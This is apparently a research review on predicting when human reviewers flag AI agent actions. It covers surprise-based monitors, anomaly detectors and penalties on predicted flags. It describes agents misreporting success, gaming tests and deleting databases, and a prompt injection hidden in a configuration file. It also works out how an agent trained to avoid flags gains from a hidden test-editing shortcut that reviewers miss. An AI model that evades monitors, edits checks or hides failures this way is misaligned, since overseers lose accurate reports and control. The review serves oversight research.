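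F1 can't settle which model is preferable because it doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Suppose a needless question takes one minute of the user's time and a missed intervention takes M minutes. On these 251 steps, the trained Gemma's errors take 29M + 8 minutes and Gemini's take 16M + 74. Gemma therefore loses less time than Gemini only if M is below about 5. Once M passes about 9, asking at every step loses less time than using either model. With an agent that could delete a database, a missed intervention may take thousands of minutes, so neither model is accurate enough to decide alone when to ask.

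The researchers also wanted to reward predictions made at the right moment, and designed a timing score:

score = σ(c − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps between each earlier false alarm and the real intervention. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A perfectly timed prediction with no false alarms scores 1. A single false alarm two steps before the intervention lowers the score to 0.75, while a single false alarm five steps before lowers it to about 0.02.

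The printed formula would give 0.68 to a model that never predicts anything, but the published table gives such a model 0, so the calculation must include a rule missing from the formula. Always predicting an intervention scored 0.151, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without any training on the data, and the trained Gemma scored 0.303. So training gave little advantage over a good general model on timing, too.

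Models tailored to one style of supervision usually did best on users with that style, which supports forecasting for a particular reviewer. But for takeover users, whose data contained only 11 interventions, the model trained on hands-on users did better. The researchers excluded hands-off users from training and testing because those users had no interventions to predict. A deployed predictor would also run on such users, and every alarm it raised for them would be false.

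### What users thought of the forecast

Guo and colleagues then used the tailored models to decide when their web agent, PlowPilot, asks for input. Four of the original participants and 12 new people tried it. Their ratings on six questions about qualities such as effort, control and speed were on average 36.8% better than those for the earlier agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

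The study's design doesn't support the researchers' claim that the whole gain came from modelling interventions. They make this claim because the underlying agent was the same, but they didn't randomly assign people to the two agents, and the new participants never used the old one. They pooled the new and returning participants after finding no significant difference between them, but for two of the six questions they report only that p was above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

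PlowPilot also interrupted people less. Users might have been just as satisfied with an agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments, and without that comparison the ratings can't show that the forecast was accurate. In the earlier test, the general version of the model behind PlowPilot predicted only about a fifth of interventions. Satisfaction is a poor measure of oversight because users can be happy with an agent that seldom asks and still miss errors they would have wanted to correct.

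### How quickly drivers react

Driving research has better records of behaviour. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, modelled when drivers brake or swerve to avoid hitting the car in front. The Waymo researchers measured reaction time from the first surprising evidence, meaning the first sign that contradicts what the driver expected. Older models assumed a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds after the brake lights come on, but a driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake and has no need to react to its lights.

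They stop measuring the build-up of evidence when the car ahead is growing in the driver's view so fast that a collision course is obvious. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time. From 36 real crashes and near crashes, they estimated that

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

If the evidence builds up over two seconds, the formula predicts a response after about 1.6 seconds. This ramp-up time had a correlation of 0.55 with response time, so it explains about 30% of the variation in response time. The formula also explained 62% of the variation between the average response times in four simulator studies, which ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, though four averages is a very small sample.

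Two annotators watched the videos and decided when the surprising evidence began, using written rules about what a driver would expect. The result therefore supports the idea that reactions follow from violated expectations, but doesn't show that an automatic surprise score can predict them.

The researchers also wanted a benchmark for attentive drivers, so of 60 events they excluded 5 in which the driver never responded, 14 in which the driver had looked away and one in which the driver was drowsy. The formula predicts when an attentive driver will react, but not whether a given driver will react at all. For reviewers of agents, it is usually harder to predict whether they will react than when, since many of them aren't looking.

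Engström and colleagues also outline an automatic version, which they demonstrate on one simulated example of a car cutting in. A model trained on recorded driving computes the surprisal at each moment. These amounts add up, though older ones gradually decay, and the driver acts when the total reaches a threshold.

The same idea could help with agents that misbehave gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer keeps half of the previous total at each step, adds the surprisal of the new action and stops the agent once the total reaches 5 bits. The reviewer would stop the agent immediately for deleting the shop's test, which scores 6.64 bits. Three actions of 3 bits each would give totals of 3, 4.5 and 5.25, so the reviewer would stop the agent at the third, though no single action would have been enough. With actions of 2 bits, the total would never pass 4, and the agent could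 continue indefinitely. Nobody has fitted such a model to reviewers, but the data needed are simple, since the model adds only a threshold and a leak rate (the share of the total lost at each step) to the surprise scores.

### Surprise that could have happened

Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, report a correlation above 0.82 with human judgement, the most impressive figure in this group of studies. However, surprise potential measures how much the predicted paths of other road users would change if one car had behaved differently, which is not the same as surprise. The best version replaces the car's last few seconds of motion with another manoeuvre, such as a turn, and runs the prediction again. If the other cars' predicted paths hardly change, the scene has low surprise potential, even if something strange happened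 in it.

To check the measure, the researchers had five annotators each compare 1,000 pairs of scenes and choose the more "interactive" scene in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to rank all the test scenes, and compared that ranking with the one from surprise potential. The 0.82 correlation is therefore with a model of five people's judgments about interaction. Both the reward model and the surprise measure use motion-prediction networks, so they may agree partly because they make the same errors.

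Simple rules, such as counting nearby cars or measuring how close they were, correlated below 0.3 with the same ranking. The large gap suggests that comparing what happened with what might have happened captures something the rules miss.

For forecasting flags, surprise potential may be most useful as a measure of relevance, which formulas based only on probability lack. A similar score for agents would measure how much a different action at this step would affect the rest of the project or the shop's customers. Reading old project history would probably score low and changing the discount rule would score high, whether or not either action surprised the developer. This score would supplement a surprise score rather than replace it, because a routine, correct change to the discount rule would score high too.

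### Comparing the results

| Study | What the model predicted | Source of the right answers | Result | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reitter and colleagues | The path an operator would plan | Operators' earlier paths | No published result on surprise | None |
| Horvitz and colleagues | Surprising traffic in 30 minutes | A rule about rare traffic | About half caught, with 5% false alarms | None reported |
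| Kerstholt | Moves a player found unexpected | 25 players' answers | Weighted F1 of 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Guo and colleagues | Intervention at a given step | Web users' actions | F1 of 0.302 | 0.257 |
| Engström and colleagues | When a driver responds | 36 recorded conflicts | Correlation of 0.55 | 0 for any fixed time |
| Ding and colleagues | Which scenes are more interactive | A model of five annotators' choices | Correlation above 0.82 | Below 0.3 |

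The scores in the table aren't on a common scale, but results look stronger where the task is less like forecasting a flag. Models ranked whole traffic scenes well. Models that predicted one person's reaction to one action, as a flag predictor must, barely beat simple alternatives or didn't beat them. The amount of data may matter more than the kind of task, though, since the studies by Kerstholt and by Guo and colleagues each had at most a few hundred positive cases.

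No study measured expectation, surprise and intervention in the same people. Guo and colleagues recorded interventions without asking what users had expected, and Kerstholt recorded opinions in a game where nobody could stop a move. So even if a model predicted interventions successfully, we couldn't tell whether it had detected surprise or some other pattern, such as people's tendency to step in when a page has a complicated menu.

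### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use people reviewing agents on work they understand. One group would guess the next action in paused trajectories, to provide the expectations. A second group would review the same trajectories and be able to stop the agent. The groups would be separate because asking people to guess at every step would make them more attentive than reviewers usually are. Afterwards, the reviewers would rate how surprising they had found a sample of the actions, including some they had let pass. Independent experts would judge which actions were harmful.

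The main test would compare two flag predictors that are identical except that one also receives the surprise score. Both would use the reviewer's usual flag rate, the position in the session, the format of the request and how destructive the action is. If the surprise score doesn't improve predictions for new reviewers and new tasks, it isn't worth estimating. The researchers should choose the threshold in advance and report how many flags the predictor catches when people have time to review, say, 5% of actions.

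The test also has to be much larger than those so far. Estimating a catch rate of about 30% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 flags. If reviewers flag one step in eight, as in CowCorpus, collecting that many flags takes about 2,600 test steps, ten times as many as Guo and colleagues had. If they reject only 3% of requests, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do, it takes nearly 11,000 requests. Both figures are too low in practice, because flags from the same reviewer tend to resemble one another.

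Some suitable records already exist, such as *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real users' sessions with coding agents and distinguishes several kinds of objection. In one session, a user asked the agent to change a project's README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

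A surprise score for single actions might forecast the interruption. It would be much less likely to forecast the complaint about the broken feature, since the user was objecting to the result and may never have read the commands. A predictor fitted to all objections would mix these cases, so its builders should score them separately. Researchers also can't learn from sessions like these what users expected or which harmful actions they overlooked. They could use the sessions to train a predictor and find realistic cases, but would still have to run the experiment to learn whether surprise explains the flags.

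## Are surprising actions the harmful ones?

Even if a surprise score predicted overseers' flags well, it would improve safety only to the extent that surprising actions are also harmful. An action can be surprising, harmful, both, or neither, and AI systems have produced examples of all four.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A coding agent deletes a company's live database and its backups | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes a winning move that experts take for a mistake |
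| Expected | A coding agent writes a login check that lets the wrong people in | A coding agent corrects the shop's discount rule |

Both harmful cases come from incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. At PocketOS, an agent on a routine task used an access token that also happened to allow deletions, and wiped the database and every backup in about nine seconds. The coding agent of a company called Lovable wrote the login check, which was reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A reviewer would expect an agent to write a login check for such an app, and would have had to follow the logic to notice the error.

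### A good move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the program's move 37 in the second game. That is a surprisal of 13.3 bits, twice the score of the deleted test in the shop example. DeepMind's founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

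Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated chance of being played, and it led to his only win. A reviewer who vetoed every move with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance would have stopped both moves.

AlphaGo assessed the likelihood and quality of moves separately. Google's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. Google first trained the networks on 30 million moves by human experts, until the program predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. Like the policy network at that early stage, a surprise score estimates what a person would do. Judging whether an unlikely move is good requires something like the value network.

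Most Go moves that no expert would play are bad. AlphaGo found a good one in Move 37 because it was searching for moves that win. How to interpret an unlikely action therefore depends on the agent that chose it. A strange command may be a clever fix if the agent knows the code better than its reviewer, but it is more likely to be a blunder if the agent is weak. The final score of a Go game also helps show whether a strange move was good, whereas a reviewer who stops a strange command may never learn whether it would have worked.

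### How many harmful actions would a filter catch?

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter sends the most surprising actions to a reviewer. The filter flags 60% of the harmful actions and 5% of the others (both figures are invented). That makes 60 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only 10.8% of the 555 alerts are correct. The filter misses the other 40 harmful actions because they looked ordinary.

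Reviewing the 555 actions that trigger alerts is still much better than picking actions at random, since 555 random actions would include only five or six harmful ones. It might also weaken the low-prevalence effect, since harmful actions would make up nearly 11% of what the reviewer sees instead of 1%. But the 9,445 actions that trigger no alert still include the other 40 harmful ones, about one in 236.

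A stricter threshold can reduce the false alarms but not the misses. If the filter flagged only 1% of harmless actions and still caught 60 of the 100 harmful ones, 38% of its alerts would be correct. To catch the other 40 by their surprise scores, it would also have to flag a large share of the ordinary actions they resemble.

The share of correct alerts also depends heavily on how common harm is. The same filter gives these results:

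| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Alerts | Share correct | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,250 | 92% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 555 | 10.8% | 40 |
| 10 | 506 | 1.2% | 4 |

Researchers often test detectors on data in which about half the cases are bad, as in the top row. A detector that does very well on such data can still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

### Which failures do people notice?

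The 40 missed actions matter more if ordinary-looking harm tends to be serious, and users seem to believe it does. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that people had described on Reddit into 23 kinds, then asked 73 experienced users to read examples and rate, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing.

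Bypassing a security control had the highest severity score, at 4.24. Users expected this failure to be hard to catch, along with reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Unnecessary requests for permission scored only 1.93 for severity. Excessive flattery is visible in the agent's replies, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Only 4 of 17 had experienced an agent passing a check without doing the work. The researchers paraphrased one Reddit user's complaint of that kind as "Asked to make failing tests pass, it added @skip and won."

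Participants gave opinions on written scenarios that made it plain something had gone wrong. Nobody measured whether they would have noticed the failures in a real session. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only found it plausible did. Familiar failures would therefore tend to be rated mild and obvious, which could explain part of the correlation. Also, someone who has never noticed an agent bypassing a security control can't know whether it has happened to them.

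Reports from memory are an even poorer guide. Before showing any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant sort, and nobody mentioned flattery. A flag predictor trained on complaints written after the event would be learning from a small, unrepresentative sample of users' objections.

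A surprise score would handle two kinds of failure in Wang and colleagues' incident records differently. In 152 of the 695 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people, as with Lovable's login check. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, as at PocketOS. In a case like PocketOS, a forecast of the reviewer's surprise could pause the command before it runs, while the reviewer's own surprise comes too late. An accurate forecast would not flag the login check, because the reviewer would see nothing odd. The figure of 152 must understate how common hidden failures are, because the records include an incident only if someone eventually discovers it.

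An agent can make a failure look like the expected outcome by claiming success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks and found that agents claimed success in 13% to 79% of their failures, depending on the model. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The three sets of tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that hidden failures depend partly on what the other party can see.

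### Rare, wrong or both

Reviewers may also object to actions that a statistical score treats as ordinary, because people's idea of "normal" depends partly on what they think is right. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and a third gave the normal amount. Participants put the average at four hours of television but the normal amount at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with 33% expected by chance.

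They also fitted a formula to the mean answers:

log(normal) = constant + 0.70 × log(average) + 0.33 × log(ideal)

Halving the average while keeping the ideal the same lowers the predicted normal amount by 38%, while halving only the ideal lowers it by 20%. The average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The 93% is so high partly because the quantities differed greatly in size, from a few hours to many calories. Bear and Knobe also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so ideals may matter less for other quantities.

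A developer who has often seen agents edit tests gives such an edit a 25% chance, so its surprisal is only 2 bits. If this developer also believes agents should never edit tests, they may still find the edit abnormal and flag it. A predictor that uses only the 25% estimate would miss this. Its builders could ask reviewers how often agents take an action and, separately, how often they should, then check whether the second answer improves the forecast.

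The same mixture could make reviewers more tolerant of bad habits. The formula implies that if agents began to edit tests more often, the number of edits people consider normal would rise, even if their ideal stayed the same. This is an extrapolation, because Bear and Knobe's participants judged amounts and didn't decide whether to stop anything.

### Learning what is normal from past runs

A monitor can look for unusual behaviour without modelling a reviewer. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built one that learns which tools an agent uses, and in what order, from logs of normal runs. It cuts these runs into short, stable sequences, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each occurs. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one rule is that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis reports any new run that contains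 an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as sending someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

In its best result on the hospital task, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. The published scores imply that half of the test runs were abnormal. If only 1% had been abnormal, about 23% of the alerts would have been correct at the same error rates.

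TraceAegis learns what is normal from everything in its logs, while a reviewer has seen only some of those runs and has views about how the agent ought to behave. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relationship between tools. If a harmful sequence were included in the logs as normal, later evidence wouldn't remove it, whereas a reviewer who learned that the sequence had caused damage would probably start to object to it.

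In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model on successful trajectories and on copies with planted errors. The model therefore learned the kinds of abnormality they chose. In a test set with equal numbers of good and bad trajectories, it found 82% of the bad ones and identified the exact faulty step in 54%.

About a third of the planted errors were wasteful steps that didn't change the outcome. In one example, an agent cleaned an object it had already cleaned. TrajAD flagged the repetition, while a model without the special training passed it because the task still succeeded. A human reviewer might also flag it or let it pass. Continuing to run without progress was the most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data, at 15% of all reported failures, but a single repeated step may not bother anyone.

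### Can surprise catch harms that no rule foresaw?

Rules catch only what their writers thought of, whereas a monitor that reacts to anything unusual could also catch attacks nobody anticipated. Ruan's team tested TraceAegis on a working agent that looked for security flaws in software, while colleagues at their technology company attacked it. In one attack, instructions hidden in a public project's configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, and replaced a normal web address in the code it ran with a script that opened an outside connection. Ruan's team considers this attack hard to catch by checking steps one at a time, because it contained no openly malicious text. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such attacks, but the attackers had designed them to disturb the order or conditions of the agent's steps, which is what TraceAegis checks. The figure covers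 only attacks, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested surprise more directly. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict features of the agent's next step, such as its text and use of tools. It adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On unsafe trajectories that other researchers had collected, it caught 31% overall. It did best on cases where the agent used more access than it should have, catching 51% of them, but caught only 4% of those where the agent gave inaccurate information. Nobody had to write a rule about access for the monitor to catch the access cases, which supports using surprise as a warning sign.

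The monitor did worse than simple rules on failures that someone could anticipate. Dubey compared it with a program that recalculates the agent's stated totals from the data the agent received. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs, so if 1% of runs failed, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. The program caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call increased the catch rate to 96%. But these checks work only if someone knows in advance which totals and calls to verify, and that may not be possible for an open-ended coding task.

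A monitor based on surprise also reacts to harmless change. When Dubey fitted one to one language model's runs and used it on another's, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated healthy runs from bad ones no better than chance. Refitting it to the new model largely fixed this. A company that updated its agent without refitting the monitor would get many false alarms, which would make harmful new behavior hard to pick out.

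Some failures contain no surprising action. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs. They found only 66 with a step after which the agent could no longer complete the task. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, often with a polite message handing the customer over to a person.

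Naagarajan and Streif also measured how far each run departed from successful ones. Scores based on the agent's text were higher for a failed run than for a successful one only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scores based on the numbers inside the agent's language model did so 79% of the time, but a reviewer reads the text and never sees those numbers. The text-based scores reached about 80% on another set of runs, then fell back to 55% when the researchers changed only the model that played the customer.

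## What does an agent gain by avoiding predicted surprise?

A forecast that misses some harmful actions is still useful for choosing what to review. Training an agent to keep the forecast low is riskier, because the agent can gain from harmful actions that the forecast misses. Yet roboticists have built machines that avoid surprising people, with good results. Whether the same approach is safe for AI agents depends largely on what else they could do to earn their reward.

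### Choosing the plan a person expects

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan, but people would much prefer the other two. In explicable planning, the robot picks the plan that minimises

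cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot accepts to match the expectation.

Zhang and colleagues can't directly observe the plan a person expects, so they estimate the distance from labels. They assume that people understand a robot by linking each action to a task. Someone watching a rover labels each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting a box, and leaves the label empty if the action seems pointless, such as driving back the way it came. A plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, and the planner uses the predicted scores to guide its search.

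The researchers tested this on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but all looked alike. Thirteen people watched videos of a lowest-effort plan and an explicable plan for each of eight problems. They could link 78% of the actions to the task in the lowest-effort plans and 97% in the explicable ones, and average comprehensibility scores rose from 6.9 to 9.7 out of 10. The researchers had picked problems where the lowest-effort plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the lowest-effort plan was already the most explicable, so the usual gain would be smaller.

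In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) represented people's expectations as a second planning model. They asked 20 drivers how a self-driving car should behave, for example whether it should signal before changing lanes, and built the model from the majority's answers. Their program compares the car's plan with the closest plan from this model by looking at the actions in each plan, how those actions enable one another, and the situations each plan passes through. Comparing the actions alone is not enough because a car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first.

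The drivers also marked each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and a regression learned to predict a plan's score from the three distances. It explained 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. The regression had only 159 rated plans to learn from for the car and 40 for the robot, so these figures may partly reflect how closely a flexible method can fit a small sample. Better evidence comes from new plans for 13 test problems with the car. People scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient one on all 13, and on seven of them the explicable plan was less efficient.

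The benefit of the extra effort depends on why people expected a different plan. The delivery robot's quickest plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people expected separate trips because the drink might spill. The robot's planning had not accounted for that risk, so matching their expectation improved its behaviour. In the blocks task, people didn't know which blocks were heavy, so the robot did extra work to match a mistaken expectation. This made its behaviour easier to follow but no more useful.

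A machine can also exploit people's mistaken expectations, deceiving them by conforming to what they wrongly believe. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a robot doing this as an extreme case for future work. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book about this line of research, describes how the same models of people's expectations can support cooperation, obfuscation or lies.

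### Changing the expectation instead

A robot can also leave its plan alone and correct what the person believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a simulated robot in a building damaged by a disaster. The supervisor outside has the old map, so a route around fresh rubble looks like a pointless detour. The robot's program searches for the smallest set of corrections to the supervisor's map that would make the robot's route the best one.

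In a game, 27 people played a robot's supervisor and earned points for judging correctly whether its plan was the best available. They usually judged correctly after an explanation. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the supervisor's map. Plans that were best on the supervisor's old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. These averages come from partly different maps, so the comparison is rough, but a robot that explains its plan can evidently use one with a much lower cost than if it conforms to the supervisor's old map.

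A coding agent could likewise tell the developer that the shop's test is out of date before editing it. But the robot's corrections in the study were always true, so the results don't show whether people would catch a false one. An agent penalized for flags gains from any explanation the reviewer believes, true or false.

### When a hidden shortcut pays best

The robots in these studies had to do the task to reach their goal. A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests can often get it without doing the work. Suppose its developers train it to maximise

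reward − λ × forecast probability of a flag

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The agent has three ways to deal with the shop's failing test. The shortcuts earn more on average because they also work when the agent can't find the bug. All the numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | Reward | Flag probability | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work: correct the comparison | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
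| Open shortcut: delete the test | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −14.5 |
| Hidden shortcut: edit the test to accept the full price | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

With no penalty, deleting the test scores best. To find where one behaviour overtakes another, divide the difference in reward by the difference in flag probability:

- The hidden shortcut overtakes the open one at λ = (1.5 − 1.4) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.13.
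- Honest work overtakes the hidden shortcut at λ = (1.4 − 1.0) / (0.05 − 0.02), or about 13.3.

So the hidden shortcut is the agent's best option over a hundredfold range of penalties. A developer who raises λ step by step would see the flag rate drop from 80% to 5% at λ = 0.13 and might conclude that the penalty had worked. If the developer hadn't thought of the hidden shortcut, they would calculate that honest work beats deletion when λ is above 0.64 and might choose a λ of 1 to be safe, in which case the agent would edit the test.

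Setting λ to 20 from the start causes other problems. Suppose the agent finds an unusual but better fix, with a reward of 1.6 and a 10% chance of a flag. This fix would score −0.4, while the ordinary fix scores 0.6. Above a λ of 50, even the ordinary fix scores less than zero, so an agent that can avoid flags by doing nothing would do nothing.

A high λ also requires a very precise forecast. Honest work scores higher than the hidden shortcut only because its flag probability is three percentage points lower. If the predictor wrongly gave both 5%, no penalty would be large enough to favor honest work. Estimating a 5% flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 reviewed examples of that shortcut, and developers are unlikely to have that many examples of something reviewers rarely notice.

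Raising the forecast for the hidden shortcut helps much more than raising λ:

| Flag probability of the hidden shortcut | Values of λ at which it scores best |
|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | Everything above about 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 to 13.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 to 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 0.65 or more | None |

But a more accurate flag predictor won't produce this improvement. If reviewers flag the edited test 5% of the time, 5% is the correct forecast. To raise the forecast while keeping it accurate, the developers would have to help reviewers notice more, for example by showing them every change to a test. Otherwise they would have to penalise something other than predicted flags, such as a monitor's estimate that the agent has cheated.

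The penalty improves behaviour when reviewers flag the harmful options noticeably more often than the honest one, and those options don't earn much more reward. The robot with the light bulbs is roughly in this situation, since everyone can see a broken bulb. The penalty may also work when a hidden shortcut exists but the agent never finds it. Training strengthens only behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that often corrects code and almost never edits tests may settle on honest work once deletion is no longer rewarded. An agent that is more capable or trained for longer would be more likely to find the shortcut of editing tests.

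### Feedback from people who see part of the work

The calculation assumed that the hidden shortcut had a low flag probability. One reason such probabilities can be low is that reviewers see only part of what an agent does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare pairs of trajectories, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and training maximises that reward. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues assume that people see only something like a log, form a belief about what lies behind it, and prefer the trajectory with the higher expected value under that belief. If the program ignores people's limited view, training maximises how good the work looks to them.

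In one example, an agent has to install software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the developer can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented values, that skipping is worth 0 to the developer, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the developer also loses the error message. If the developer sees no mention of the software and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, they value the result at −3. When the installation fails, hiding the error therefore raises the developer's estimate by 2, from −5 to −3, but lowers the actual value by 1, from −5 to −6.

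Hiding a failure benefits the agent unless the developer puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. But that much suspicion can also penalize an agent that rightly skips a hopeless installation. At 90%, skipping gets the agent −5.4, which is worse than the −5 for trying and visibly failing, so the agent would waste the developer's time on the attempt.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. The person overestimates the agent's work by more than they would if the agent behaved in the best way, and the agent's score rises. In the second problem, overjustification, the agent reduces people's underestimation of its work but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't the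 best, it must show at least one of these problems relative to the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

The researchers also trained agents in small simulations with a simulated evaluator. In a second installation task, a successful installation leaves no message by default. When the evaluator thought silence was 90% likely to mean success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the evaluator thought it was only 10% likely, the agent learned to produce long logs that the evaluator disliked. These simulations confirm the reasoning in cases the researchers built to show it, but don't estimate how often real training goes wrong.

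The theory concerns people's comparisons, but a penalty for flagged actions has the same weakness. A trusting reviewer assumes the best about an edited test in a long list of changes, just as they would about a silent log. A more suspicious reviewer would also flag more honest edits, so changing how much reviewers trust the agent doesn't replace showing them what it did.

### Working out what the reviewer believed

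A low flag rate may mean that reviewers don't mind an action or that they don't know about it. A program that models their beliefs could try to distinguish the two. When Lang and colleagues gave the training program the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback didn't determine which behaviour was best. In that case, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two possibilities. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit the feedback as well as the true one does.

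*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. An evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they care about it. The true value applies the same weights to the features that are actually present.

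In a hypothetical example, an evaluator rates a valid piece of code 2 without noticing its security hole. They notice the hole in a second valid piece and rate it −3. A program given the evaluator's beliefs can infer that validity is worth 2 and a security hole −5, and correct the first piece's value from 2 to −3. A program that ignored those beliefs would have contradictory ratings for two pieces with identical features, and might average them to −0.5. If the evaluator had never noticed a security hole, their ratings would be consistent with any weight for it, even a positive one.

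Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true objective if these conditions hold:

- The value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features.
- The program knows which features the evaluator believed were present in everything they rated.
- The program can tell which features any trajectory actually has.
- The evaluator's beliefs are varied enough that adding and subtracting them, in suitable amounts, can produce any combination of features that could really occur.

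Under the last condition, evaluators can miss a problem often, but they must sometimes believe they have seen it. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for some missing cases.

The program can replace the evaluator's own concepts with any set of features rich enough to express both the evaluator's values and their feedback, as long as the feedback then leaves only one possible objective. Lang and Forré suggest using the numbers inside a capable language model as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier version from its training that might share people's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. Studies of reading times slightly support using earlier versions, but matching how fast people read is weak evidence that a model would miss the same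 security holes.

The third condition is also hard to meet. A program that can recognise a security hole in any trajectory could already serve as a monitor for security holes. Modelling people's beliefs would add an estimate of how much they would mind what the agent did if they knew about it, which is useful when an agent's actions have many effects and nobody has decided how to weigh them.

### Staying close to what a trusted person would do

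Developers can also keep an agent's behavior close to a model of how a trusted person would act. They commonly do something similar when training language models, by limiting how far the model moves from an earlier version that only imitates text. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to define Bayesian surprise. Here the agent's action probabilities replace the new beliefs, and the imitator's replace the old ones.

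If an agent always takes the same action, the divergence equals that action's surprisal under the imitator. Limiting the divergence is therefore close to penalizing the agent for surprising an observer who expects it to act like the trusted person.

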